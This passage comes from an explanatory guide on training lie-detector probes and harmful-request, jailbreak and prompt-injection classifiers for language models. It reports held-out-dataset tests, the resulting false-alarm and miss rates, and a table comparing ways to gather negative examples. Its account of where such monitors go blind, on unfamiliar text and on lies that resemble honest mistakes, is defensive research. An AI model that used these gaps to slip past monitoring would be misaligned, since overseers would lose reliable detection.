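The other kinds of negative examples already cover opinions fairly well, so the developer needn't hurry to collect more opinions. Stories and code need to be in the training data, and including them barely reduces the number of lies the detector catches. Honest mistakes are harder to handle. Adding them removes most of the false alarms, but the detector then catches 71% of lies instead of 88%, presumably because it can't distinguish many lies from mistakes. More examples of mistakes might not help. The developer may need a different type of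 probe or more varied lies, or she may have to accept either more false alarms or more missed lies.

The test also gives a rough estimate of the false positive rate on kinds of text that she hasn't thought of. The full detector has a false positive rate of 1% in an ordinary test, but the average in the "held out" column is 22%, with a range from 2% to 46%. If unknown kinds make up 2% of harmless traffic and behave like the average, the overall rate will be about 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 22%, or 1.4%. Five kinds are too few for a precise forecast, and the kinds she hasn't thought of may be harder for the detector than the ones she tested.

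In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran a similar test with real data on linear probes that detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Fomin held out one harmful or harmless dataset at a time and trained on the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in an ordinary test to 0.912 on held-out datasets.

Five of the datasets were entirely harmless. The probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of Enron emails when its training data contained none, and 0.8% of a separate set of Enron emails when its training data included some. For the other four datasets, the false alarm rate when each was left out of training ranged from 0.4% to 7.6%. Enron emails made up about a quarter of this harmless text but more than 60% of the false alarms, so leaving one kind of harmless text out of training can account for most of a probe's false alarms.

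The lowest rate, 0.4%, was for Dolly's everyday instructions, possibly because similar instructions from other datasets remained in the training data. Fomin warns that the test underestimates the problem when datasets were built in similar ways. A developer should therefore hold out related sources together, such as all encyclopedias.

The test requires training one classifier per kind. Fomin needed only minutes for each linear probe, but fine-tuning a guard model that many times could be impractical. Fomin also tried seven standard techniques for making a classifier depend less on where its data came from, such as giving some examples more weight, but none closed the gap. A developer who finds a large gap in coverage will therefore probably have to collect the missing kind of text.

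### The methods compared

| Method | Cost | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples generated from written rules | Low per example, but someone has to keep the rules up to date | Kinds of harmless text missing from training | Moderate: removing the examples clearly hurt Anthropic's classifiers, in one company's tests on one subject |
| Samples of real traffic | Privacy safeguards and review of high-scoring examples | Training data and thresholds that don't match actual use | Strong for setting thresholds, weak for training |
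| Mined false alarms | Repeated training and a human check of each alarm | Unexpected false alarms on text the developer already has | Strong for images, moderate for text |
| Questions written by experts | High per example | False alarms on harmless look-alikes | Weak: published results don't isolate their effect |
| Minimal edits and crossed designs | Moderate, and higher with each added property | Confounders that the developer can name | Strong for the confounders tested, weak for any others |
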